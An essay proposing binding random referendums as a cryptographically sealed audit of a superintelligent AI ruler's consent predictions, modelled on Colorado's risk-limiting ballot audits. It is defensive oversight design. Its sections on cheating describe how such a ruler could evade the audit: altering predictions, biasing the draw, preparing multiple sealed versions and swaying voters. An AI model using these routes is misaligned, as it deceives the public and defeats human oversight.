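# Randomized Holdout Referendums as Audits of AI Predictions of Popular Consent

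## What a holdout referendum checks and how one would run

A holdout referendum is a binding popular vote on a decision picked at random from a longer list. It tests a forecast of how people would vote. Suppose a superintelligent AI system, the ruler, governs a country and justifies each decision on the grounds that the people would have approved it. Call its forecast of a popular vote's result (yes or no, and by what share of votes) a consent prediction. Officials cannot hold a referendum on every decision, but they can put a small random sample to a vote and compare the results with predictions that the ruler fixed beforehand. If the predictions are accurate for the sample, that is evidence that they are also accurate for the decisions that never went to a vote.

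A holdout referendum tests only the claim that a vote would have gone the way the ruler said. A ruler could pass and still govern badly, since majorities sometimes approve bad policies. Accurate predictions also can't settle the separate dispute over whether a predicted yes amounts to consent.

### Why a ruler would rely on predicted votes

The idea that a machine could make voting unnecessary is at least seventy years old. RealClearMarkets' *For Investors Trying to Price Risk, AI Polling Is Long Overdue* (2026) retells Isaac Asimov's story "Franchise" (1955), in which a computer called Multivac picks one representative American, a store clerk named Norman Muller. It asks him about trivia such as the price of eggs, monitors his bodily responses, and computes the result of the presidential election without him ever voting for anyone.

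The modern case for something similar is that people don't have time to vote every day or study dozens of issues, as AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) points out. An AI proxy that has learned a person's views might therefore infer their vote, or eventually cast it. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) says that with accurate enough models of what people believe, a government could in theory hold an "election" for every decision, with AI agents voting. It adds that using AI systems as human proxies in high-stakes settings is controversial.

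Modest versions already exist. Online deliberation platforms collect far more statements than any participant can vote on, and according to *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024), some predict how each person would have voted on the rest. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) tuned language models to the preferences of individual Brazilian volunteers and tested these "digital twins" on policy choices the models had not seen.

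If a ruler could perfectly predict how a whole population would vote, and acted on those predictions, every decision would match the result of a referendum. The ruler could then argue that holding the vote adds only expense and delay. That argument depends on the predictions being right, and so far only the ruler has vouched for them.

### Why its own word cannot settle the matter

People usually check an official's claim by looking at the reasons for it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that this breaks down when the governor is far more capable than the governed. Theories of legitimate government mostly assume that the two have roughly comparable minds. John Rawls, for instance, held that political power needs a justification that citizens can assess for themselves. Rost distinguishes opaque reasoning, which people lack the tools to read, from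 incomprehensible reasoning, which they can read in full but still cannot follow. Better tools may cure opacity. Rost treats only incomprehensibility as a structural failure of legitimacy, and he expects it in a superintelligent governor, because a system whose advantage comes from thinking in ways people cannot would lose that advantage if it were limited to ways they can.

Another route draws on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who defends the service conception of authority in *The Problem of Authority*. On this view, an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people act on reasons that already apply to them. As Rost reads it, people need not understand how the authority reaches its directives. They need only be able to judge its track record, much as sailors rely on a tide table that few of them could calculate. People must therefore be able to form reliable beliefs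 about whether the authority is legitimate. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, calls this the knowability condition and criticises Raz's account because of it.

Rost thinks this is the most promising way to make an AI governor legitimate, but doubts that it is sufficient. The governor's interventions change the world so much that nobody can say what would have happened without them. The governor can also foresee which measures people will use to judge it, and influence those measures. Rost sees a regress behind both problems. An independent evaluation needs good measures of performance, but judging whether those measures are good may take abilities that only the governor has. The governor's own reports that its predictions are accurate would also need checking.

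Holdout referendums avoid part of this problem, mainly because they check something so limited. The statement "61 percent would vote yes" is easy to understand even if its derivation is hard to follow. People actually vote on the sampled decisions, so nobody has to estimate what they would have done. The regress also stops early, because a vote count directly measures what the ruler claimed to know, rather than standing in for a deeper quantity that only the ruler can see. Rost's worry about shaping the measure remains, since a ruler that can predict a vote can probably also influence it.

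### The nearest existing proposals

In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes an autonomous system that consults a human overseer on a tiny random fraction of its actions and otherwise does what it predicts the overseer would have said. The system cannot tell in advance which actions will be selected, so every prediction concerns a consultation that might really happen. Christiano mentions in passing that a whole electorate could fill the overseer's role, a "democracy-in-the-loop". His example of a small probability is 0.001 percent, at which a ruler making 1,000 decisions a year would face about one vote a century. He notes that an overseer who steps in that rarely may have forgotten what the job is. The real consultations serve mainly to keep the overseer in practice and give the predictor something definite to learn from. The proposal includes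 no step for sealing predictions beforehand and no number of wrong predictions at which the system would lose its authority.

*Distilled Human Judgment: Reifying AI Alignment*, by an employee of the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, gives a more everyday version. A teacher has 1,000 assignments to grade but only manages 100. Several AI models grade all 1,000, and she uses the model that best matches her 100 grades to grade the rest. The people who submit models don't know which assignments she graded, so their models have to do well on all of them. One pilot used this method to divide more than $170,000 among about 4,300 open-source software projects, with 50 to 70 jurors rating a subset. In both cases, the human sample is used to choose among rival models. A country with one ruler has no alternative to choose, so it has to use its sample to judge whether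 the only candidate is good enough, which is harder.

Nobody appears to have published a worked-out scheme for auditing a ruler by random referendums, so for now any design combines methods from other audits. It takes the fixed record and the public draw from ballot audits, in which officials compare a random sample of paper ballots with the machine count. It also follows tax authorities in examining some cases at random, whether or not they look suspicious.

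### The audit in seven steps

Take a ruler that makes 1,000 decisions a year, of which 60 go to real votes.

1. List the decisions. The ruler publishes a decision register, the complete public list of the year's 1,000 decisions, each in the form of a question that voters could answer yes or no. The list has to include proposals that the ruler would drop because it predicts a no. Otherwise the audit could catch measures imposed on an unwilling majority but never measures withheld from a willing one. A decision missing from the register should have no legal force, or the ruler could simply leave out the awkward ones.

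2. Seal the predictions. For each decision the ruler writes down its consent prediction, adds a long random number, and publishes a cryptographic commitment: a short string of characters computed from the two together. Nobody can work back from the string to the prediction, and the ruler cannot find a different prediction that fits the same string. (Without the random number, anyone could compute the strings for every plausible percentage and look for the match.) The result is a sealed prediction. Secrecy matters because voters who had read the forecast might follow it, or vote against it out of spite.

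3. Draw the seed. Only after the ruler has sealed all 1,000 predictions do officials generate the seed, a public random number, for example by rolling dice before witnesses. A published formula turns the seed into 60 entries in the register, and anyone can repeat the calculation. These are the held-out decisions.

4. Hold the votes. The 60 go to holdout referendums, perhaps on four voting days with fifteen questions each. The ruler settles the other 940 according to its predictions.

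5. Open the predictions. After the count, the ruler publishes the 60 predictions with their random numbers, and anyone can recompute the strings and see that they match. If the ruler declines to open one, the auditors should score it as an error.

6. Compare. The auditors set each prediction beside its result and count the errors. Each held-out decision stands for about 17 in the register.

7. Act on the result. A rule announced before the draw says how many errors the ruler may make. If it passes, it may go on acting on its predictions for another year. If it fails, it loses that power, and decisions go back to voters or to an elected parliament until it has earned the power again.

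The audit depends heavily on sealing the predictions (step 2) before drawing the sample (step 3). A ruler that knew the draw before sealing could predict the 60 sampled decisions carefully and write whatever suited it for the other 940. If it cannot tell which decisions will be drawn, it cannot single them out for accurate predictions, so its record on the sample is a fair guide to its record on the whole register.

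The threshold in step 7 affects the chances of two errors. The audit might pass a record that should fail, and its risk limit is the maximum chance it allows of this happening. It might also raise a false alarm by failing a ruler whose accuracy is within the tolerated level. With only 60 votes, lowering the chance of one error raises the chance of the other.

Step 7 depends on the ruler's cooperation, because votes can reveal that the predictions are bad but cannot make the ruler step back. The Arbital page acknowledges that every form of oversight needs the cooperation of the system being overseen, and Rost notes that sanctions work only on an agent that cannot get around them. The audit therefore suits a ruler that will obey the rules but may be wrong, or less than truthful, about the people. If the ruler is willing to ignore the result, the audit can at most warn everyone else.

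### What counts as an error

A vote contradicts a prediction if the ruler predicted the wrong outcome, or predicted the right outcome but missed the vote share by more than a margin fixed in advance, say five percentage points. Either counts as an error. The ruler's error rate is the proportion of all decisions in the register for which a real vote would contradict the prediction, and the 60 votes are used to estimate it.

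Checking only outcomes would make the test too easy. If voters would approve 900 of the 1,000 proposals, a ruler that knew nothing about them could predict yes every time and be right nine times in ten. Predicting the share of yes votes to within five points would be much harder. The Collective Intelligence Project, which tests AI stand-ins for public opinion, takes a similar approach. According to eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025), its evaluators have a model predict how a group's answers to a new question will be distributed, then compare the prediction with the actual distribution.

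Comparing only vote shares would also be inadequate. If the ruler predicts 51 percent yes and the vote comes in at 49, the error is small, but the ruler would have imposed a measure that the people rejected. If it predicts 90 percent and the vote comes in at 52, the measure still passes, but the ruler has badly overestimated support. Auditors should report the two kinds of error separately, since predicting the wrong outcome is more serious. They also have to tolerate some errors, because even an excellent forecaster will sometimes get a near-tie wrong.

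### Why the vote must bind

The 60 votes need to be binding to test the ruler's claim, which is about what people would decide. Advisory votes would be cheaper and safer, but people answering a question with no consequences may stay at home or use the vote to protest about something else.

It would also leave the ruler free to explain away any result it disliked. Rost describes a real check with this weakness, the European Union's "yellow card". If national parliaments holding a third of the allocated votes object that a draft law intrudes on national powers, the European Commission must review the draft, but it may then keep it unchanged. Twelve parliaments triggered the procedure for the first time in 2012, against a proposed regulation on the right to collective action. The Commission withdrew the proposal but said this was because it lacked support among member governments, so it is unclear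 whether the parliaments' objections had any effect.

When the vote on a held-out decision is binding, the people may choose something that the ruler rightly thinks is a mistake, and their choice stands. In the example, this can happen on at most 60 of 1,000 decisions, but some of those 60 could be important.

### Four ways to cheat

A ruler could cheat the audit in four ways. It could change its prediction after seeing the result. It could bias the draw so that the sample contains mostly easy decisions. It could work out in advance which decisions will face a vote and take care only over those. Or it could sway voters towards the result it predicted.

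Sealing the predictions guards against the ruler changing them later, and a public seed guards against a biased draw, provided the cryptography and the source of randomness are sound. That assumption is riskier with a superintelligence than with an ordinary cheat. Keeping the ruler from recognizing which questions are likely to reach the ballot is harder, because it might guess from the calendar or from how officials behave. Swaying the voters may be the hardest to prevent, because between the draw and the close of the polls the ruler has the list of 60 questions and the result that would match each prediction.

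## Colorado's ballot audits and sealed predictions

Colorado already runs an audit in this order, although it checks vote counts rather than forecasts. Officials fix a record, roll dice in public to draw a sample, and compare the sample with the record. The state held its first coordinated set of these audits, called risk-limiting audits, in November 2017, according to *Next Steps for the Colorado Risk-Limiting Audit (CORLA) Program* (2018). People read a random sample of paper ballots and keep sampling until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If they never find that evidence, they count every ballot by hand.

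### From upload to dice to paper

Colorado voters mark paper ballots. A scanner reads each ballot, prints a number on it, and saves the voter's choices under that number in a file of cast vote records. Officials can therefore match any record to its paper ballot, and vice versa.

The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) sets the timetable. By 2 p.m. on the tenth day after the election, each county must finish its count, compute a hash of its cast vote records (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file), and upload the records and the hash to the state. It must do the same for its ballot manifest, which lists where every ballot is stored.

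Three days later, the Secretary of State holds a public meeting where randomly chosen audience members take turns rolling a ten-sided die until they have twenty digits. The state immediately publishes these digits as the seed. Software turns the seed into a list of ballots for each county, and anyone with the seed and the manifests can repeat the calculation. The list must be published before midnight.

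Audit board members from different parties then fetch the listed ballots, or watch staff fetch them. They check the seals on the storage boxes against the log and type in what they see on each ballot. The software compares their reading with the cast vote record.

Yellow Scene Magazine's *Statewide Bipartisan Post-Election Audit Complete* (2026) reports that counties counted ballots from the June 30, 2026 primary until July 10 and that officials rolled the dice on July 13. The resulting seed was 49006417086137856424. Boulder County's *2026 Primary Post-Election Risk-Limiting Audit (RLA)* (2026) reports that on July 14 the audit board examined 289 of the county's 100,423 ballot cards and found no discrepancies.

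The risk limit, which Colorado defines as the largest chance that an audit fails to detect and correct a wrong outcome, was 3 percent. The rule caps it at 5 percent for statewide contests and 10 percent for countywide ones. A sample of 289 ballots can be enough, as in Boulder's Republican primary for Congress, where the winner led by 2,721 votes in the county. For that lead to be false, the machines would have had to credit her with at least 1,361 of the runner-up's votes, on about 1.4 percent of all cards. A random sample of 289 would include none of those cards only about 2 percent of the time.

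The Republican on the board that certifies Boulder's results declined to sign despite a clean audit, mostly because of statewide election policies, according to Boulder County's *Official Results for 2026 Statewide Primary Election Posted following successful Risk-Limiting Audit* (2026). The other members certified the results without him.

### What the auditors find

The Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025) says that no audit since 2017 has found a discrepancy caused by the voting system failing to work as intended. The state repeated this claim after the November 2026 midterms, according to Focal News' *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says* (2026).

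The wording is careful because discrepancies do turn up. The Colorado Department of State's *2024 Primary Election Risk-limiting Audit Discrepancy Report* lists 14 of them, on ten ballots. Five arose because the audit board entered the wrong information. Four more came from one ballot in Douglas County, where the board had pulled the wrong sheet. The state attributed another four to election judges who had misread a voter's marks during the original count. It called the last one a "voting system limitation". A voter had marked a choice and then withdrawn it without choosing anyone else, and the machine, working as intended, still counted the vote.

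The state wrote these explanations itself and describes them as interpretations that are "not definitive". The Colorado Department of State's *2024 General Election Risk-limiting Audit Discrepancy Report* has a further category, "voter mistake", for ballots that voters did not fill in as instructed. That may be reasonable for a smudged oval, but a ruler could use both categories to excuse its own wrong predictions, by saying that its model worked as designed or that the voters misunderstood the question. An audit of consent predictions should publish every error, as Colorado does, and let the ruler comment, but the comments should not change the score.

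Georgia's audits are coarser because officials count whole batches of ballots by hand and compare the totals. In the 2024 audit, 381 of 442 batches matched exactly, and the state attributed the discrepancies in the other 61 to normal hand-counting error, according to Sightseers' Delight's *Georgia audit confirms presidential election results* (2024). For the November 2026 midterms, officials hand-counted more than a million ballots across 20 contests and matched the reported results in 99.98 percent of vote opportunities, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026).

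Totals would be a poor way to check a ruler's predictions, because errors in opposite directions cancel. A ruler that overestimated support by ten points on half its decisions and underestimated it by ten on the rest would look perfectly accurate on average. Colorado's method of comparing one record with one ballot is the better model, and following it would mean comparing each sealed prediction with the vote on that decision.

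The two states also differ in who rolls the dice. In May 2026, Georgia let twenty participants roll them at an event open to the public (Homan, *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election*, 2026). In November, randomly picked state employees rolled them (WSB-TV, *Georgia election 2026*, 2026). Under Colorado's rule, staff roll the dice only if no members of the public attend. A ruler's audit should probably be stricter still, since the state's employees would be working for the ruler.

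### Why the order matters

Counties upload their records before the dice are rolled for the same reason that the ruler seals the predictions before the draw. If the dice were rolled first, a dishonest official in Boulder could correct the 289 records that the auditors were going to check and leave false ones everywhere else. Uploading first prevents this, because twenty ten-sided dice can produce 10^20 seeds and nobody can prepare for all of them.

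Paper ballots carry the same risk. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) warns that an adversary who knew the seed before officials had fixed the order of the ballots might arrange the stacks so that the sampled positions held ballots supporting a false result. Everything to be sampled therefore has to be fixed before the first die is rolled.

Colorado also leaves little time after the dice roll to swap the selected ballots. Counties finished the 2026 primary audit two days after the roll, so anyone attempting a swap would have had to get past the seals before then.

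Holdout referendums should not copy the way Colorado chooses which contests to audit. The Secretary of State selects them, taking into account how close they are and whether clerks can finish in time, and only the ballots are drawn at random. If the ruler or its officials had a similar choice, they could keep awkward subjects out of the draw, so the seed should select from the whole decision register.

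### What escalation achieves

People and scanners will occasionally disagree about a hand-marked ballot, so any audit of reasonable size will find some discrepancies. A discrepancy doesn't mean the wrong candidate won. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) considers whether officials should respond to an error by counting every ballot, and recommends collecting more evidence first.

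Colorado conducts its ballot audits in rounds. If the sample leaves too much risk, the Secretary of State draws more ballots. After the 2022 election, several counties, including Kiowa, Lincoln and Routt, needed a second round (Colorado Public Radio, 2022). The discrepancy report for the 2024 general election uses data from a third round. The state can order as many rounds as it needs or go straight to a full recount (Tingley, 2026). Results become official only after the audit, and any recount it leads to is binding, according to Verified Voting's *Colorado Audit Laws*.

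The full hand count matters even if officials almost never need one. *SOBA* (Benaloh, Jones and colleagues, 2011) points out that a risk-limiting audit cannot turn a correct outcome into a wrong one, since an unlucky sample only leads to unnecessary counting that confirms the same winner. If the reported winner actually lost, the audit will probably lead to a full count, and its result replaces the reported one.

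If auditors cannot find a sampled ballot, they treat it as a vote for the runner-up, so losing ballots never helps the reported winner. Scoring an unopened prediction as an error follows the same principle.

### Sealing a prediction

Colorado's counties give the state their files along with the hashes, so the state can read the files. The ruler's predictions have to stay secret until the vote, so the ruler publishes only commitments to them. *An Overview of End-to-End Verifiable Voting Systems* (2016) compares a commitment to a locked box that one person hands to another.

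The simplest version uses a hash function such as SHA-256, which always turns the same text into the same string of 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that produce the same string. This makes the commitment binding, so the ruler can't swap predictions later.

The ruler hashes each prediction with a random number, called a salt. Without it, an opponent would have only 1,001 possible vote shares to try, from 0.0 to 100.0 percent. In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) measured a laptop making 100,000 commitments in a fifth of a second. At that speed, an opponent could try every share for all 1,000 decisions in about two seconds.

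Benaloh and colleagues recommend salts of at least 128 bits, which gives about 3.4 × 10^38 possible salts for each prediction.

Each prediction needs its own salt. Suppose the holdout referendums take place on four voting days and the ruler opens the first 15 predictions after the first day. If all 60 predictions shared a salt, anyone could then use it to work out the other 45 before those votes took place.

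### One tree for 1,000 predictions

Say the ruler predicts that 61.3 percent will vote yes on decision 417. It picks a salt and computes

leaf 417 = H(417, yes, 61.3, salt)

where H is the hash function. It does the same for every other decision. The ruler could publish the 1,000 resulting strings as a list, but a Merkle tree reduces them to one.

To build the tree, the ruler adds 24 blank entries, which brings the total to 1,024. It hashes leaf 1 with leaf 2, leaf 3 with leaf 4, and so on, which leaves 512 strings. It pairs those in the same way to get 256, and after ten rounds one string remains, the root. The ruler publishes the root before the dice roll. Changing any prediction would change its leaf and every string above that leaf, including the root.

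Suppose the dice select decision 417. After the vote, the ruler reveals the prediction and its salt, along with ten strings from the tree. The auditors compute leaf 417 from the prediction and salt. They hash it with leaf 418, then hash the result with the string covering leaves 419–420, and continue with the strings for 421–424, 425–432, 433–448, 385–416, 449–512, 257–384, 1–256 and 513–1,024. At each step, the string covering the lower numbers goes on the left. If the final result equals the published root, the revealed prediction is the one the ruler sealed. The check takes eleven hashes and reveals nothing about the other 999 predictions.

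At this size the tree is mainly a convenience, since a list of 1,000 hashes is only about 32 kilobytes. Karamuk and colleagues use a plain list and leave a tree version for future work. With a tree, though, officials can read the 64-character root aloud before the dice roll, and everyone present can write it down.

The tree covers only what the ruler put into it, so someone other than the ruler should count the government's decisions and compare the total with the register. Colorado requires a similar check. Each county must keep a ballot manifest independently of the voting system and check that it has as many cast vote records as the manifest has ballot cards. In Boulder both numbers were 100,423.

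### Only one sealed version

Because the commitment is binding, the ruler cannot open leaf 417 as 61.3 percent one day and 48 percent another. It could still prepare several commitments and later reveal the convenient one. If it sealed each decision separately and nobody counted the commitments, it would need only two for each close question, one predicting yes and one predicting no.

A single root makes this harder, because the ruler has to choose among whole trees. To be sure of having the right outcome on ten close questions, it would need 2^10, or 1,024, trees. A computer can easily make that many, so the rules have to allow only one root per year. Auditors should also accept a prediction for decision 417 only from position 417. Otherwise the ruler could use the 24 blank entries for second predictions on awkward questions.

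Karamuk and colleagues calculate how much repeated attempts help a cheat. If ten items on a list of 1,000 are bad and an audit opens 100 at random, a cheat with one sealed list has a 35 percent chance that no bad item comes up. With five lists to choose from, the chance that at least one passes is 88 percent. In their design each list gets its own draw, because the sample depends on the list as well as on the random number. With public dice and a numbered register, every version of the predictions would be tested on the same 60 decisions, though the ruler could still prepare several versions and choose the one that predicted best.

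Their solution is to agree on a name in advance and register the commitment under it with several independent servers, each of which rejects a second commitment under that name. The auditors require a receipt from every server, so one honest server is enough to stop a second version. They also query the servers directly to see what is registered under the name. Otherwise a cheat who disliked the draw could abandon the commitment, blame a server that failed to respond, and start again under a new name. For a national audit, the law could fix the name, such as "consent predictions 2031", and fail the ruler if two roots appeared under it.

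A superintelligent ruler might be able to break into all the servers, so newspapers should print the root too. It might also find a weakness in the hash function that lets it open one leaf in two ways. As a backup, officials could lock a paper copy of the predictions in sealed boxes with a custody log, as Colorado does with its ballots. But someone with access to the boxes could read the predictions early.

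### Where the analogy fails

A Colorado ballot exists before anyone rolls the dice to choose the audit sample. If an audit board misreads a ballot, it can look at it again, and nine of the 14 discrepancies in the 2024 primary were auditor mistakes of this kind. A holdout referendum, by contrast, creates the votes that it compares with the prediction. Voters learn that their question has been drawn, people campaign, and the result may depend on that week's news. The check would come weeks or months after the draw instead of two days, and the ruler would be in office the whole time. Officials could recount the ballots, and should run an ordinary ballot audit on any close result, but a second referendum on the same question would take place under different conditions.

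A related problem affects the 940 decisions outside the sample, which never go to a vote. In an election with paper ballots, the correct outcome is whatever a full hand count would show. Without a paper trail, Benaloh and colleagues note, "correct" can only refer to what the outcome would have been if the system had worked. Similarly, nobody can look up whether the people would have approved the 940 decisions. Random selection still lets auditors estimate how many the people would have rejected, but not identify which ones.

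A full count is also impractical for the referendum audit. Boulder could have counted all 100,423 cards by hand if necessary, but holding 1,000 referendums a year would mean nearly three a day and would remove the reason for having predictions. Without a full count, the audit can reject a bad record but cannot correct every wrong decision in it. A false alarm is also more serious, because it could take power away from a ruler that was predicting well, while in Colorado it leads to extra counting.

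### What escalation could mean instead

If the ruler makes somewhat more errors than the rules allow, officials could roll the dice again to choose another 60 decisions for a vote, which is the closest equivalent of Colorado's second round. This works only while those predictions are still sealed and the decisions are still open, because voters who have lived under a law for six months are answering a different question from the one the ruler made its prediction about. Colorado does not make results official until the audit is over. A country could not leave 940 decisions waiting all year, but it could postpone the ones that would be hardest to undo.

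Lawmakers would have to write the rule for a second draw before the first. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* notes that repeated testing gives a wrong result more opportunities to pass. A ruler that could ask for another round after each failure would eventually pass by chance.

Officials could also let voters decide every open question on one subject. Suppose six of the ruler's eight errors concern housing, and the register contains 35 housing decisions. Voters could decide all of those still open. For housing, the audit would then end as Colorado's does, with real votes replacing the claim being tested.

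If the errors are many and scattered, more sampling will mostly confirm that the predictions are bad. When an election's paper trail is unreliable, Benaloh and colleagues recommend declaring no outcome and rerunning the election. The equivalent here would be to take away the ruler's power and have an elected parliament reconsider the year's decisions. Parliament could start with the decisions whose predictions were closest to 50 percent, after making the ruler open all 1,000 predictions.

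## How many real votes are needed

Boulder County could check an election with 289 ballot cards because the winner's lead showed how many ballot records would have to be wrong for the result to be wrong. An audit of AI predictions has no such lead, so lawmakers must choose an error rate they refuse to accept. That rate and the risk limit determine how many holdout referendums are needed.

### When every prediction is right

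Suppose the ruler's error rate is p and the dice select n decisions. Each vote agrees with its prediction with probability 1 − p, so all n agree with probability (1 − p)^n. A risk limit of 5 percent means that a ruler with error rate p should get through at most one time in twenty:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and therefore reverses the inequality, gives

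n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The audit needs 59 votes without an error to rule out an error rate of 5 percent, 299 to rule out 1 percent, and 2,995 to rule out 0.1 percent.

Aslam, Popa and Rivest derive the same formula for recounting precincts in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, and give a version simple enough for mental arithmetic. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the required sample size is about 3/p. The sample should be large enough that a ruler with the feared error rate, p, would be expected to make three errors in it.

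The formula doesn't include the size of the register. Aslam and colleagues compare this to looking for black grains in well-mixed sand, where a handful is enough whether the sand fills a cup or covers a beach. A fixed percentage is therefore a poor rule. Six percent is 60 votes on a register of 1,000 decisions, but only six in a small town with 100. If five of the town's 100 predictions were wrong, six votes would miss all five 73 percent of the time.

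### A register of 1,000

The formula is slightly too cautious for a real register, because no decision is drawn twice. Suppose 48 of the 1,000 predictions are wrong. The first draw misses them with probability 952/1,000, the second with probability 951/999, and so on down to 893/941 for the sixtieth. The product of these 60 probabilities is 4.8 percent. With 47 wrong predictions, the product is 5.1 percent, just over the limit. Sixty correct predictions out of 60 therefore rule out 48 or more errors in the register, but not 47.

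Aslam and colleagues wanted election officials to be able to do this on a pocket calculator. To rule out b or more errors among N decisions, their formula asks for

(N − (b − 1)/2) × (1 − 0.05^(1/b))

votes, rounded up. For a register of 1,000 it gives these numbers:

| Errors to rule out | Votes needed, all correct |
|---|---|
| 50 or more | 57 |
| 10 or more | 258 |
| 5 or more | 450 |
| 1 or more | 950 |

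The audit in the last row is hardly a sample. An audit of reasonable size can show that errors are uncommon, but not that there are none.

### False alarms

Requiring a perfect score often removes good rulers from power. A ruler that is right 99 percent of the time has a 55 percent chance (0.99^60) of making no errors in 60 votes, and so a 45 percent chance of losing its power.

Allowing one error in 60 cuts the false alarms to 12 percent, but a ruler with a 5 percent error rate would then pass 19 percent of the time. Keeping the risk limit at 5 percent while allowing errors takes more votes:

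| Errors allowed | Votes needed to rule out a 5% error rate | Chance that a ruler with a 1% error rate fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 45% |
| 1 | 93 | 24% |
| 2 | 124 | 13% |
| 3 | 153 | 7% |

These figures ignore the finite size of the register, which slightly reduces the number of votes needed. Even so, 60 votes a year is clearly too few for a test that is both strict and fair. Doubling that number would improve the test considerably.

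The number of votes needed also depends on what counts as an error. *Doing More With Less* (Ek, Blom and colleagues, 2025) studies ballot audits that simply count mismatches between records fixed in advance and the paper ballots. This is very close to checking sealed predictions. The method is easy to explain, but it treats harmless mistakes the same as serious ones. In the paper's simulations, this sometimes made little difference to the sample size and sometimes required a much larger sample.

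Auditors could test for wrong outcomes and missed vote shares separately, using the same votes, perhaps with a limit of 5 percent for wrong outcomes and 10 percent for missed vote shares. If the ruler has to pass both tests, the chance of wrongly passing it is no higher than with either test alone, but the chance of wrongly failing it goes up.

### Adding up the evidence vote by vote

The tests so far fix the number of votes in advance. Officials would want to check the results after each voting day and stop once they were convinced, but with an ordinary test, each extra check gives a bad ruler another chance to pass by luck. Modern ballot audits solve this problem with a running score called a test supermartingale. *Adaptively Weighted Audits of Instant-Runoff Voting Elections* (Ek, Stark and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a score that starts at 1, never becomes negative, and on average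 does not rise if the hypothesis under test is true.

The hypothesis here is the pessimistic one, that the ruler's error rate is 5 percent or more. The auditors compare it with a hopeful alternative of 1 percent. A correct prediction has probability 0.99 under the alternative and 0.95 under the pessimistic hypothesis, so it multiplies the score by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042. An error multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. If the error rate really is 5 percent, the average multiplier is

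0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.99 + 0.01 = 1

At higher error rates the average is below 1, so a bad ruler's score has no tendency to grow.

By Ville's inequality, such a score has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the auditors keep sampling. The score is like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar in a game that is fair or worse, and who plans to quit on reaching $20. If the gambler reached $20 more than one time in twenty, their average takings would exceed the original dollar, which is impossible in such a game. The auditors can therefore check the score as often as they like and pass the ruler when the score reaches 20. Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas (2021) note in *RiLACS* that auditors may also keep sampling afterwards without raising the risk limit.

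If the ruler makes no errors, the score reaches 20 after 73 votes. With one error it takes 113 votes, and with two it takes 153. If there are four voting days a year with fifteen questions each, a ruler with no errors would pass on the fifth voting day, and a ruler with one error on the eighth. A ruler whose true error rate is 1 percent would need roughly 120 votes on average.

Sixty correct predictions would have passed the fixed test, but they bring the score only to 12. The score grows more slowly because the bet leaves room to recover from an error. The zero-error rule is the same method with a much riskier bet, in which the alternative is a ruler that never errs. Each correct prediction then multiplies the score by 1/0.95, and the score passes 20 after 59 votes, but a single error reduces it to zero permanently. Auditors may choose any alternative, provided they choose it before seeing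 the vote.

The audit has no full count to fall back on, so it also needs a score at which the ruler fails, and 1/20 is the natural choice. By the same argument in reverse, a ruler with an error rate of 1 percent or less has at most a 5 percent chance of ever scoring that low. Two errors in the first seven votes would bring the score below 1/20, as would three in the first 47. Ek and colleagues identify the underlying test as Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test.

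### The one decision that matters

All these calculations count a change to parking fines and a declaration of war as one decision each. Suppose the ruler is right about 999 decisions and disastrously wrong about the thousandth. Its error rate is an excellent 0.1 percent, but the random draw has only a 6 percent chance of selecting the disastrous decision for a real vote. If one such decision occurred every year, the audit would more likely than not miss all ten in a decade.

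The simplest remedy is to always hold a vote on the most serious decisions, which the law could list as wars, emergency powers, and changes to the voting rules or to the audit itself. Switzerland already requires referendums on some decisions. But if 20 of the 60 votes went to such decisions, only 40 would remain for the other 980, and 40 correct predictions would rule out only error totals of 70 or more, or about 7 percent. The auditors also shouldn't add the 20 mandatory votes to the random sample. The ruler can identify those votes in advance, so its accuracy on them is weak evidence of its accuracy on the rest.

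Critics could pick some of the questions as well. Aslam and colleagues conclude that if a losing candidate may choose some precincts to audit, the candidate should choose first and the random sample should come from the rest. They don't count the candidate's choices toward the audit's statistical confidence, because the candidate may choose badly. An opposition party could choose ten decisions from the register in the same way, as long as it chose them after the ruler had sealed its predictions.

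Another option is to divide the register into strata, such as housing, health and defence, and draw some decisions from each. This guarantees that every subject is tested, but provides little evidence about any one of them. With twelve subjects and five votes on each, five correct predictions on housing are still compatible with an error rate of nearly 45 percent on that subject.

Auditors can combine the p-values from the separate strata to judge the register as a whole. *Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)* (2018) uses Ronald Fisher's formula, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values, multiplies the sum by −2, and compares the result with a chi-square distribution that has two degrees of freedom for each stratum. Two strata with p-values of 0.10 combine to 0.056. But 50 errors could be spread over the strata in many ways, and the auditors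 have to rule out every one of those ways.

The best way to combine the strata depends on how the errors are spread among them. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, examine this for machine-learning systems monitored on several streams of data. Suppose there are twelve subjects, each with a running score that rises when the ruler makes errors, and the alarm threshold is 20. If every score is 1.3, their product is 23, which triggers the alarm, but their average is only 1.3. If housing has a score of 300 and the others have 0.7, the average is 26, which triggers the alarm, but the product is only 6. Multiplying is therefore better at detecting a ruler that is slightly bad at every subject, while averaging is better at detecting one that is very bad at a single subject. Bharti and colleagues also build a test that balances the two methods and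 does reasonably well in either case.

### Sampling in proportion to stakes

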